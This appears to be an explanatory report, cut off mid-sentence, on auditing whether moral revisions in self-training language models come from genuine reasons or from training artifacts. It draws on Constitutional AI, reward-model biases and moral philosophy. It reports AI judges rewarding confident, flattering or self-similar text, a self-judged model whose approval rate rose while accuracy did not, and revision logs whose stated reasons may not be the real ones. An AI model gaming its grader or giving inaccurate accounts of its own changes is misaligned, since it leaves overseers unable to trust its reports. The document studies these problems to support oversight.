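# Auditing the reasons behind moral revisions in self-improving language models

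## How a language model's moral views change when it trains itself

A language model generates text one word fragment at a time, choosing each partly at random from the likely continuations. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each continuation is. Developers now let models write and grade some of the training material for their successors, and a successor can make different moral judgments from its predecessor, even though nobody asked for the change. One proposal is to audit each change by asking whether it came from a reason relevant to the moral question or from a side effect of the training process.

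### Moral views and revisions

A language model chooses each fragment of text partly by chance, so it can answer yes to a moral question and no a minute later. Because a single answer is weak evidence, it makes more sense to treat a model's moral view as a stable tendency to give a certain verdict, measured over many sampled answers.

In an invented example, a tester asks version A of a model twenty times whether a doctor may tell a dying patient a comforting lie about the prognosis, and the model answers yes 14 times. Version B, one round of training later, answers yes 7 times out of 20. A change like this between versions, from leaning towards the lie to leaning against it, is a revision. A tester who took only one answer from each version could easily miss it. If the true rates are 70% and 35%, the two answers would match 44% of the time, and about 10% of the time they would suggest that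 the model had moved towards accepting the lie.

Language models can give different answers when asked the same moral question repeatedly. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on moral questions about healthcare, asking each question ten times per condition. The typical configuration gave its most common answer in 63 to 84% of trials, depending on the question. The answers were on five- or seven-point scales, which leave more room for variation than a yes-or-no question. Results were steadier in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, for which van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, three times each. A model's verdicts differed between repetitions in 4 to 13% of cases. However, retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Such a change isn't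 a revision, because the model is the same, so a tester looking for revisions has to keep the wording fixed and compare different versions of the model.

Bombaerts (2026) argues in *From Morality Installation in LLMs to LLMs in Morality-as-a-System* that training does not permanently settle a deployed model's moral behaviour. He traces that behaviour to seven components, including the training data, the moderation filters and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. In this section, a version of a model means its weights together with its governing text, because a model can help rewrite either.

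### Loops that change the weights

In a self-improvement loop, a model's own answers, critiques or judgments repeatedly shape its next version. The best-known precursor of loops that update the model's weights is *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic. To train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave it a "constitution" of 16 short principles.

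Their procedure starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It receives a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, and it usually gives one. The experimenters then ask the same model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite it. In one example, the model recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then writes that doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and finally produces a refusal. The experimenters ran four rounds of critique and rewriting for each of 182,831 prompts, then trained a fresh model on the prompts and rewritten answers, without the critiques.

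In the second stage, the new model generates two answers to a prompt. A judge model compares them using a principle, and its probabilities for choosing each answer become a label. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these labels, mixed with human labels for helpfulness. The preference model gives any answer a single score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the new model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

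Later versions combine these roles in one model. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which a single model writes answers, ranks them, and then ranks its own rankings to become a better judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) applied self-judged training directly to moral dilemmas by having a model learn from a tournament among its own arguments. The practice is also used outside research. Anthropic says that its Claude models use their constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that it can use all of this to train future versions.

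An argument can enter a self-training loop through the critique, the candidate answers, or the judge's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before choosing an answer. The argument can also be lost at any of these points. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For their larger models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. So a rewrite can improve an answer even when the stated criticism is wrong or contributes little.

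The judge's written reasoning, about privacy or danger for example, was also left out of the next stage of training, which received only a probability such as 0.6. When the judge wrote out a chain of thought, it favored one answer so strongly that the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by forcing every such probability into the range from 40 to 60%.

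The last loss happens in the weight update itself. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning the update looks like this:

change in weights = step size × sum over all answers of (score relative to rival answers × direction that makes this answer more likely)

The judge's opinion affects training only through the score. If two answers get the same score, training reinforces them in the same way, even if one won because its argument was good and the other because it sounded confident. Training combines these effects over thousands of answers on unrelated subjects, so a moral view can change because of texts that never mention it. If the winning answers all contain the same argument, training makes that argument more likely, and the model may come to use it, but nobody can identify the argument by inspecting the change in the weights. Bai and colleagues complained that no one could summarise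 the collective impact of tens of thousands of human labels, and offered a short list of principles as a partial remedy. The list is easy to read, but the 182,831 machine-made labels used to train the model on those principles are no easier to summarise than the human ones.

### Loops that edit a governing text

In the other kind of loop, the model edits its system prompt or constitution while its weights stay fixed. It reads the current text, drafts a change, tests it, and keeps or discards it. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, ran a loop of this type in which each committed prompt came with a message to the next version about what had changed and why.

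When a model revises its written instructions, it can state a single reason explicitly. For example, it might add the line "A doctor should not deceive a dying patient, because the patient's remaining choices depend on the truth." An auditor can delete the "because" clause and ask the model twenty more times whether a doctor should deceive a dying patient, to see whether its answers change. If the model revises its weights instead, the auditor has no comparable clause to delete.

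The reason for a revision can still be lost. If the model puts the rule in the prompt but the justification only in the log, later versions inherit the rule without the justification. The model may also try several drafts and keep the one whose test answers it rates highest, in which case any biases in its ratings affect which draft it keeps. Even a justification recorded next to an edit may not be the reason the model made it.

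In practice, the two kinds of loop can feed each other. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors on the title page, and Anthropic reports that it asked earlier Claude models for input on the text. Anthropic then uses the document in training. The previous version was a list of standalone principles. The 2026 version explains the reasons behind its values, because the company came to believe that models need to understand why it wants certain behaviour in order to judge new situations well. A given reason may still not reach the weights, because it has to pass through the scores and sums of the weight-changing loop.

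### Three kinds of reason

The proposal to audit revisions recognises three sorts of thing as reasons.

An argument is a series of steps from premises the model already accepts to a verdict it had not drawn from them. For example, Version A might accept that a dying patient may refuse further treatment and that nobody can refuse sensibly without knowing the prognosis, but never have drawn a conclusion from the two together.

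A new consideration is a relevant fact or interest that the earlier version left out. For example, if version A's answers weigh the patient's fear against the duty to be honest but never mention the family, who would have to keep up the lie, then the family's position is a new consideration.

A resolved inconsistency is a conflict between two verdicts that ends when the model gives up one of them. Version A might allow the doctor's lie but forbid the same lie from a nurse, with no difference between the cases that could justify treating them differently. The model could become consistent by forbidding the doctor's lie or by allowing the nurse's, and consistency alone does not determine which it should do.

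The categories partly overlap, and a consideration usually needs some argument to connect it to a verdict. The labels are useful mainly because they help an auditor decide what to check. For instance, if a model claims to have found a new consideration, the auditor can check its old answers, and the claim fails if they already contain it.

### Optimization artifacts

An optimization artifact is a change caused by features of the training process that have no bearing on the moral question. Most known artifacts come from the judge or from a reward model, which scores answers. Researchers have found them mostly on factual questions, mathematics and general chat, so there is better evidence that they exist than of how large they are on moral questions.

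- Firm wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put a phrase of the "I'm not entirely sure" type in front of answers and gave them to five reward models. All five preferred a flat wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Models that grade job interviews show the same leaning: in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610.
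- Length. An older reward model that Fein and colleagues tested favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove that bias, penalised wordiness instead, to the point of choosing short wrong answers over long right ones.
- Order. A judge may favour an answer because of its place in the comparison. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among the standard biases of model judges.
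- Authority and numbers. The same catalogue includes extra credit for statements by authority figures, whatever the evidence, and for majority beliefs, whether or not they are correct. An answer that opens with "most ethicists agree" could gain from both.
- Flattery. Reward models tend to favour answers that agree with the user, and Fein and colleagues found that simple corrections which work for length do not remove this bias.
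- Family resemblance. Judges score their own model's text higher. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains why this is hard to cure: the judge favours text that it finds statistically unsurprising, and producing such text is exactly what the same model learned to do.
- The choice of algorithm. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that different methods of preference training gave models different values even when the preference data stayed the same.
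- Overtraining. Some of the models of Bai and colleagues ended up telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most provocative prompts, because training had pushed a rewarded habit too far.

Repetition can make such faults worse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites experiments in which a model's political bias grew over successive cycles, and others in which training a model on its own judgments strengthened its preference for its own output. A bias in the judge that is too small to matter in one comparison could become a moral view after enough rounds.

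### Why the process comes under scrutiny

In mathematics, an answer key can show when a judge is approving wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school arithmetic, using each model as its own judge, and checked the results against a hidden answer key. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, which would have looked like success without the key, but the share of correct answers stayed near 20%.

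Nobody has an answer key for the doctor's lie. Some moral questions do have answers that almost everyone accepts, and it would be easy to notice if a self-training model started getting those wrong. On contested questions, agreement with people is a weak test, because people disagree and because the test can't distinguish a model that has improved on common opinion from one that has merely departed from it. Measuring how far the model's views have moved does not help either. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a monitor that combines shifts in meaning, vocabulary, structure and distribution into one drift index, and tested it on code, mathematics and truthfulness. Such an index detects that the outputs have changed, but it would give the same reading whether the model's moral views had improved or worsened.

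Auditors can still inspect how the model reached its revised views. Research on evaluating moral competence has also been shifting toward examining reasoning, for its own reasons. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests for predicting verdicts instead of examining moral reasoning, and *MoReBench* (2025) focuses on the procedure of moral reasoning more than on its outcomes. These tests examine how one model reasons about a case, while auditors of revisions also need to examine why two versions differ.

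### The doctor's lie and its two explanations

Suppose the developers of versions A and B keep a revision log that records each change, the stated reason and the evidence for it. The entry for the doctor question records the fall from 14 to 7 and the stated reason, which is that the patient's remaining choices, such as whether to go home, whom to see and which treatment to stop, depend on knowing the truth. This is a respectable reason that many doctors would give.

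Another possible explanation is that the judge in this loop rewards firm verdicts, as the reward models of Fein and colleagues did. Version A's yes answers tended to come with conditions, namely that the patient has signalled that she does not want to know and that no decision depends on it. Its no answers were short and unqualified, so such a judge would have favoured them round after round. If the no answers had carried the conditions instead, the same judge would have pushed the model towards approving of the lie.

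This explanation is also compatible with the respectable reason given in the log. Many of the flat answers may have mentioned the patient's choices, so training made that reason more common along with the verdict. Or the model may have written the entry later, when someone asked it to explain the change. It could also be that the patient's choices were the reason some of the answers changed, and the judge's bias changed the rest.

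## The case for accepting only changes that reasons produced

Version B gives the same verdict whichever explanation of the doctor example is true, and the verdict may well be right. A developer could reasonably ask why it should matter what caused the change. Philosophers have long asked the same question about people, and several of their arguments also apply to models.

### When the cause of a belief undermines it

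A debunking argument against a belief has two premises. The first identifies the process that produced the belief, and the second is that this process has no connection with the truth, so it could just as easily have produced the belief if the belief were false. The conclusion is that the process gives the belief no support, not that the belief is false. Someone who realises that he judged a bridge safe by tossing a coin needs to inspect the bridge, but he hasn't learned that it is unsafe.

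Moral judgments can be caused by things that have no bearing on how wrong an act is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* entry, people's verdicts on hypothetical cases shift with arbitrary details such as the order of presentation, and even professional philosophers are prone to this.

If the judge in the doctor example rewards firm wording, the argument applies to version B. Such a judge would have favoured whichever verdict came without conditions, so the developers learn nothing from the round of training about whether the lie is wrong.

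Version B can also state a good reason, but this doesn't help, because epistemologists distinguish having a good reason for a belief from believing something for that reason. They call the link between a belief and the reason it rests on the basing relation. Suppose two jurors know that the defendant's fingerprints were on the safe, and both vote guilty. One does so because of the fingerprints. The other does so because he distrusts the defendant's accent, but mentions the fingerprints when asked. Their verdicts and stated reasons match, but the second juror would have voted guilty without the fingerprints, and may vote guilty without such evidence at the next trial.

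A model's reason for a moral view affects how it should respond when a user changes the details. For example, a user might describe a patient who has a few hours to live and no decisions left to make. If a model objects to the comforting lie because patients still have choices to make, its objection should weaken in this case, unless it has other reasons for honesty. A model that has merely learned to prefer flat refusals would object as firmly as before. Developers can't tell these models apart if they check only the original question.

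### Judging the step between two views

Debunking explains why a bad origin counts against a new view. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor defended the more ambitious claim that a good origin can count in a view's favour.

Deep moral disputes rarely have a criterion, meaning a consideration that both sides must accept and that proves one of them right. People often assume that a moral dispute can't be settled without one. Taylor instead starts from what the other person already accepts, and asks only whether moving from view X to view Y is a gain. He calls this reasoning "ad hominem" because it addresses a particular person, not because it insults them.

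Sometimes Y explains X's failures. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked in vain for whatever keeps pushing a cannonball after it leaves the barrel. Theories of inertia removed the puzzle and explained why the search had failed. Sometimes Y has a success that X can neither explain nor dismiss. Premodern scientists sought to understand humanity's place in a meaningful order and expected little from technical control, so their view could not account for how much control modern science achieved. Taylor admits that both cases still rely on something like a shared criterion.

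In Taylor's most radical form of argument, someone who knows that he changed his view by removing a contradiction, clearing up a confusion or noticing a relevant factor he had ignored can infer that the new view is better. This reverses the usual order, in which people conclude that a change was a gain because the new view performs better. Taylor imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant. He rubs his eyes, looks again carefully, and sees a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. His new belief is much less probable in advance than "maybe an elephant, maybe not", but he is right to trust it because he knows that a careful second look corrects mistakes.

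Taylor's moral example is Pete, who screams at his parents and is arrogant towards his younger siblings. Pete has a confused feeling that the family owes him more because he is the eldest. Once he sees this idea clearly, he can't endorse it, and his view of what family members owe each other changes.

This is the best argument for auditing moral revisions by their process, because it doesn't require auditors to know the correct moral answers. Taylor argues only that Y is better than X, whatever turns out to be true, and that comparison is all developers need to choose between versions A and B.

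However, the inference works only for someone who already knows what kind of change took place. Taylor concedes that his examples often involve an inarticulate confidence. The man in the classroom has a lifetime of evidence that looking again helps, but nobody has comparable evidence about a round of self-training. Pete's case is less secure than the elephant case. His parents had given the social worker the same description that he now applies to himself, so he might have calmed down for some other reason and then borrowed their words. Taylor stipulates that clearing up the confusion caused the change, but an auditor would have to establish that.

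### Which of two clashing views should go

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have built a theory of moral change around inconsistency, which might seem the easiest kind of error to audit. As Paulo (2019) explains in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, their "consistency reasoning" starts when someone responds in opposite ways to two cases that she considers alike in all morally relevant respects. The responses are inconsistent in practice because they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. They don't contradict each other logically, since they concern different cases.

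Campbell and Kumar's main example comes from Norway under Nazi occupation. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter, collapses at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The mother fears that the Nazis will murder her family if they find him, and reluctantly concludes that the family must hand him over. Her son Marius asks what a family in Oslo should do if he were the fugitive. The thought of that family surrendering Marius repels her, and she can find no relevant difference between him and Jan, so she decides to protect Jan.

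Paulo sets out the reasoning in five steps, using Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving abroad. Many people's first intuition is that they must save the drowning child but needn't save the starving one. They then notice that the cases are similar and look for a difference, such as distance. If distance doesn't seem to matter morally, the conflict between their intuitions begins to bother them. They can then revise the weaker intuition or propose another difference, which needs to be tested with a new pair of cases. When someone objects that many other people could help the starving child, for example, Singer adds idle bystanders to the pond case.

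Consistency alone would also have allowed Marius's mother to decide that the Oslo family should surrender her son. When two intuitions are formally inconsistent, Paulo notes, at least one of them is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Campbell and Kumar advise revising "the less tenable response" (quoted in Rehren and Blunden's 2024 paper *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*), but that leaves open what makes a response tenable. A revision log entry that reads "Resolved an inconsistency" is therefore incomplete. If a model stops treating the doctor's lie and the nurse's lie differently, the log must also record why the model changed one verdict and kept the other.

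Kumar and Campbell also believe that moral progress lasts longer when it comes from reasoning rather than from cultural drift or the influence of prestigious people. If the same were true of models, later training would be less likely to undo revisions that came from reasoning, which would give developers a practical motive to prefer them.

Even for people, there is little evidence that consistency reasoning is powerful. Rehren and Blunden found that Kumar and Campbell, who claim that it is, support the claim with only three papers, all on order effects. In one of them, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to rate two ways of saving five people that each resulted in one death. One involved killing a person through direct physical contact, and in the other the death was a side effect. Participants were more likely to rate the two alike when the physical killing came first. Campbell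 and Kumar think that participants saw no relevant difference and brought their second answer into line with their first. Other psychologists suggest different explanations for order effects, such as that the causal structure of the first case shapes how people see the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the same sensitivity to order as a lapse in clear thinking. So experts can disagree about whether reasoning produced a well-documented shift in moral judgment or interfered with it. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May remain optimistic and argue that reasoning can change attitudes to charity, gay rights and eating meat, particularly within social networks. Even if they are right about these issues, an auditor can't assume that reasoning produced a given change.

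### Reasoning as the raising of a score

The best-known method for deciding which view to revise when views conflict is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in ethics. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe it as a back and forth in which a person starts from the views she already holds on a subject and tries to capture them in a few principles. Where the views and principles conflict, she adjusts one or the other until they fit. Her starting views can be general as well as particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, they differ from principles because they express her actual outlook, while principles are candidate representations of it.

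The same three philosophers had earlier turned this description into a computer model. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a fixed pool of sentences with logical relations between them. The agent's commitments are the sentences that she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. They then score the combination:

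Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the agent's commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness falls when the agent abandons her initial commitments. The weights on these three measures are the ones the philosophers chose for their examples.

The agent first keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. She then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z, and she continues alternating in this way. No step can lower Z, because she can always choose to change nothing. Since the number of possible combinations is finite, she must eventually stop.

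In one of their examples the agent starts with a contradiction. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The agent initially accepts 2, 3, 4 and 5, so her commitments to 2 and 4 clash. Putting three possible outcomes into the formula gives these scores:

| Outcome | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
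| Adopt 1 as the principle and give up 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Adopt 1 as the principle but go on accepting 2 | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| Adopt 2 as the principle and give up 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

Sentence 2 is dropped because sentence 1 explains 3, 4 and 5 together, whereas building on sentence 2 would mean losing both 3 and 4. The contradiction alone couldn't have determined which sentence to drop. Keeping the contradiction scores slightly better than resolving it in favor of sentence 2. Dropping sentence 2 beats keeping the contradiction only because account has a larger weight than faithfulness. If the weights were reversed, keeping the contradiction would score best of the three.

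Every step here is an optimization, yet the process resembles someone thinking a question through, because the score depends on how the agent's views support and conflict with one another. If the score also rewarded firm wording, the same procedure could produce optimization artifacts. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a revision just because training raised a score, and needs to find out what the score rewarded.

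The model also shows that good reasoning sometimes leaves the outcome to chance. In another example, the agent accepts sentences 3 to 7, and theories built on sentence 1 and sentence 2 do equally well. The program chooses between them at random, so two runs can end with opposite views on sentence 4 without either making a mistake. An auditor can't expect a reason for preferring one result, because none exists, but the log could at least record the tie.

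The process also doesn't always find the best answer. From 500 random starting points, 95% of runs ended at the highest possible score, and the figure fell to 88% when the researchers varied the weights instead. Beisbart and colleagues mostly value the process because it tends to lead to good states, though they leave open the view that following the right rules is what justifies a belief. If the process matters only because of where it leads, a lucky jump to the same state would be just as good. That weakens the case for a process criterion in principle, but less so in practice. Nobody can list all of a language model's moral commitments and their logical relations in order to score them, so how the model reached its commitments is one of the few things left to examine.

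### Cases that people cannot check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), gives a reason to care about this that is specific to AI. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and helped write Claude's constitution, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that advanced AIs will have to apply human concepts to situations unlike any that people have faced, and need to extend those concepts in ways that humans would endorse on reflection.

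His main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI can predict that a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how the AI words it. It can't find out which wording is manipulative just by asking, because it would have to choose a wording for that question too. Other situations may be too complicated for anyone to explain to a human.

Carlsmith separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability by default and considers disposition the main challenge. In the doctor example, this means a model that writes a respectable reason in its revision log has demonstrated only the capability, and may not form its views that way.

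Checking the results is also harder in ethics than elsewhere. Researchers can test a forecasting method on short-term predictions whose outcomes they will soon know, but they never get such feedback in ethics. Carlsmith therefore recommends, among other things, tools that help people judge, without relying on an AI's conclusions, whether it is reasoning in a way they trust.

He doubts, though, that there is always an objectively correct way to extend a moral concept. If there isn't, the second premise of a debunking argument must instead be that the cause of a belief has no connection with what people would endorse on reflection. A judge's taste for firm wording would lack that connection too. Carlsmith also warns against exaggerating the role of philosophy in AI safety. Recognising that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives takes no sophisticated reasoning, and people get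 many philosophical questions wrong without disaster. He thinks good reasoning is most urgently needed where subtle questions have very high stakes, as with manipulation.

### Four conditions for a reason-driven revision

Together, these arguments suggest four conditions that a revision should meet before anyone credits it to a reason. The formulation is this report's own.

1. Someone can identify the consideration, whether it is an argument, a new fact or interest, or a conflict between verdicts.
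2. The consideration bears on the new view, so that it counts in favour of the new verdict over the old one.
3. The new view depends on the consideration. The measure is D = P(new view | consideration) − P(new view | none), where P is the share of sampled answers that express the new view.
4. The new view depends on the quality of the consideration. The measure is Q = P(new view | sound version) − P(new view | flawed version).

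The first condition has the drawback of excluding any moral learning that nobody can put into words. The third tests the basing relation. The fourth guards against a process that would have produced the new view whether or not the argument was good.

In the doctor example, the new view is that the doctor may not tell the lie. Version A gave that answer 30% of the time and version B 65%. Suppose the auditors train two copies of version A identically, except that only one copy's training texts mention the patient's remaining choices. (If the model had edited its instructions instead, they could run it with and without the "because" clause.) The copy trained without the consideration stays at 30%, and the other rises to 65%. D is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35, the whole difference between versions A and B. An auditor who ran only this test would accept the log's explanation.

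The auditors then train a third copy on a flawed version of the reason: a doctor shouldn't lie to a dying patient because the choices she has already made depended on the truth. This version nearly matches the original in length, tone and vocabulary, but it fails because a lie told today can't affect past choices. The third copy gives the new view 60% of the time, so Q is 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05. Training on the flawed reason raised that rate by 30 percentage points, and training on the good reason raised it by only five more.

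A high D with a low Q means the consideration influenced the model, but its merit had little to do with that influence. The model may have reacted to the mention of truth and choices, or to the confident sound of a sentence with "because" in it. The revision therefore fails the fourth condition, even though the stated reason helped to cause it and the verdict may be correct. A bad argument for the opposite verdict might have moved the model just as easily. If the flawed version had left the third copy at 35%, Q would have been 0.30, and the log's explanation would look much stronger.

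Auditors can apply the quality test without knowing whether the doctor's lie is wrong. People who disagree about the lie can still agree that a lie told today has no effect on last year's choices. However, the test requires many answers. With only 20 per condition, a Q of 0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.30, and narrowing that margin to 0.05 would take roughly 720 answers per condition.

Both measures can also miss a genuine reason. If the model has two good reasons for its new view, removing one may change nothing because the other is enough, and D will then be close to zero. Q can be low because a capable model recognises the sound argument that the flawed sentence resembles and bases its answer on that argument. Auditors can reduce this risk by trying several flawed versions, including some that don't closely resemble any good argument.

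## The case against judging a moral view by its origin

A model could fail all four conditions and still hold the right view. Critics can add that people learn some moral truths without being able to say how, and that few people's moral views would pass the audit.

### Right answers from bad sources

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The structure of benzene came to a chemist in a dream, but that is no reason to doubt it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) use this case in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* to raise an objection to their own worries about biased reasoning. The objection is that if a thinker can defend an idea to his colleagues afterwards, they needn't care how he got it, because criticism will weed out the bad arguments. On this view, the developers of version B should ignore the judge's preference for firm wording and ask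 whether lying to dying patients is wrong.

The objection is right that a belief with a bad origin may be true, and people who make debunking arguments already accept this. But the benzene case works because chemists could test the proposed structure in the laboratory. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that moral argument removes errors as reliably. The quality of moral arguments is hard to assess, and if the biases in a community mostly favour the same conclusion, bad arguments for it are likely to survive.

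A hidden origin also makes criticism less effective. Someone who gives his real reason for a belief lets a critic attack either the belief or the step from the reason to the belief. For example, if he expects the stock market to rise tomorrow because a man on television said so, a critic can point out that this is a poor reason without knowing what the market will do. But if the stated reason isn't the real one, refuting it achieves little, because the believer will probably just look for another.

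Origins can also help predict the next verdict, as with the juror who distrusted the defendant's accent. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, gives a starker case to show that a right action may deserve no praise. Ron, an extremist, believes killing is generally acceptable but killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He wants to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. His decision is faultless in its content and results, but his reason for it would not stop him from killing someone who isn't Jewish.

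A view that began with a bias can later be held for good reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this "basis shifting": someone starts with a biased conclusion, investigates, and happens to find fully satisfactory grounds, which become the real basis of the belief. Version B's opposition to the lie might begin as a preference for flat refusals and, several rounds later, be based on concern for the patient's choices. Auditors therefore need to test what a view depends on now as well as what started it.

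### Moral learning without stated reasons

In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a white boy from Missouri travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's conscience tells him to report Jim, and he sets off to do it. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't go through with it and says the man is white. He feels bad because he believes he has done wrong.

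Bennett (1974) points out in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* that all of Huck's reasons favour handing Jim over, which is the wrong choice. Huck asks himself what harm Jim's owner ever did him, and is shocked that Jim would steal his own children from a man Huck doesn't even know. He has no argument for protecting Jim, only sympathy. If Huck's neighbours audited the two options, they would find several considerations for handing Jim over that they accepted as relevant, and none that Huck could state for protecting him.

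Bennett's other examples show how much harm principles and arguments can do. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, felt some human sympathy but overrode it in the name of his principles. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards argued that eternal torment is just because a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. Edwards laid out his reasons explicitly enough that he could have supplied a detailed revision log.

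Bennett recommends checking principles against sympathies, but he doesn't think sympathy should always win. He thinks, for example, that ghastly incidents in the Second World War shouldn't have turned an Allied soldier into a pacifist. But experience can rightly force a revision, as it did for the poet Wilfred Owen, who went from enthusiastic soldier to near-pacifist during the First World War. Owen's change is easier to audit than Huck's because his poem about a man dying in a gas attack describes what the old principle, that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country, had left out.

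On Arpaly's preferred reading, Huck has a reason too, but doesn't know it. During the journey he keeps noticing that Jim shares his language, superstitions and ignorance. He gradually starts to see Jim as a person like himself, and even apologises to him, but never concludes that slavery is wrong. On this reading, Huck is reluctant to betray Jim because he sees that Jim is a person, which is also why betraying him would be wrong.

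Some psychologists trace moral intuitions to fixed, automatic emotional reactions. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, cites research suggesting that the emotional system is instead a flexible learning system. If so, an intuition may draw on a great deal of experience that the person can't put into words. A language model also learns from examples, and might pick up a sound moral distinction that nobody has named, which an audit would reject if it accepted only reasons the model could put into words.

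Part of the reply is that someone other than the person who acted can identify the consideration, as the first condition requires. Arpaly does this for Huck, but it is easy to credit someone with a better reason than he had. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the end of the novel, where Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer turn Jim's rescue from captivity into a game. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats, spiders and snakes. Huck shows no concern. He later decides that Jim is "white inside", which makes Jim an exception and leaves Huck's belief in slavery intact.

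Clarke suggests that when Huck met the slave hunters, he had unconsciously recognised only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. This explains Huck's behaviour up to that point as well as Arpaly's account does, but it has very different implications for how he will treat anyone else. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions.

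In a later draft, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly points out that her argument doesn't depend on Twain's character. For example, a man who thinks drinking is immoral might buy a drink for a friend in crisis because it will help her relax and talk. He does the right thing for the right reason while believing it is wrong. Such cases seem possible, but an observer still needs a way to recognise them.

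Auditors have an advantage over readers of Twain because they can vary the case and ask the model again. If version B's verdict changes with the patient's remaining choices across hundreds of variants of the dilemma, but not with irrelevant details, this is evidence of moral learning even if the model explains itself badly. Some improvements will still follow patterns that no auditor recognises.

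Without such evidence, saying that the model has learned something isn't enough. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and others, accepts that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning but argues that philosophers still need to say why a given intuition is trustworthy. What a system learns depends on its feedback, so if the judge rewards firm wording, a more flexible learner will just get better at producing it.

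### People would fail the same audit

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that reasoning usually produces people's moral judgments. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001), he describes a story about a brother and sister who decide to make love once, using two forms of birth control. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the birth control, or they mention emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many end by saying they just know it's wrong.

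According to Haidt's "social intuitionist model", a quick intuition normally produces a moral judgment, and reasoning follows when someone asks for a justification. The person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. Haidt thinks private reasoning can change a judgment but rarely does.

Haidt also shows how easily a researcher can mistake a justification for a cause. An earlier study found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and attributed their opposition to that belief. Haidt replies that opposition to abortion could just as plausibly have produced the belief. When a reason and a new verdict always appear together in a revision log, the verdict could likewise have produced the reason.

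Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral views with a trick borrowed from stage magic. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the others rated topical issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

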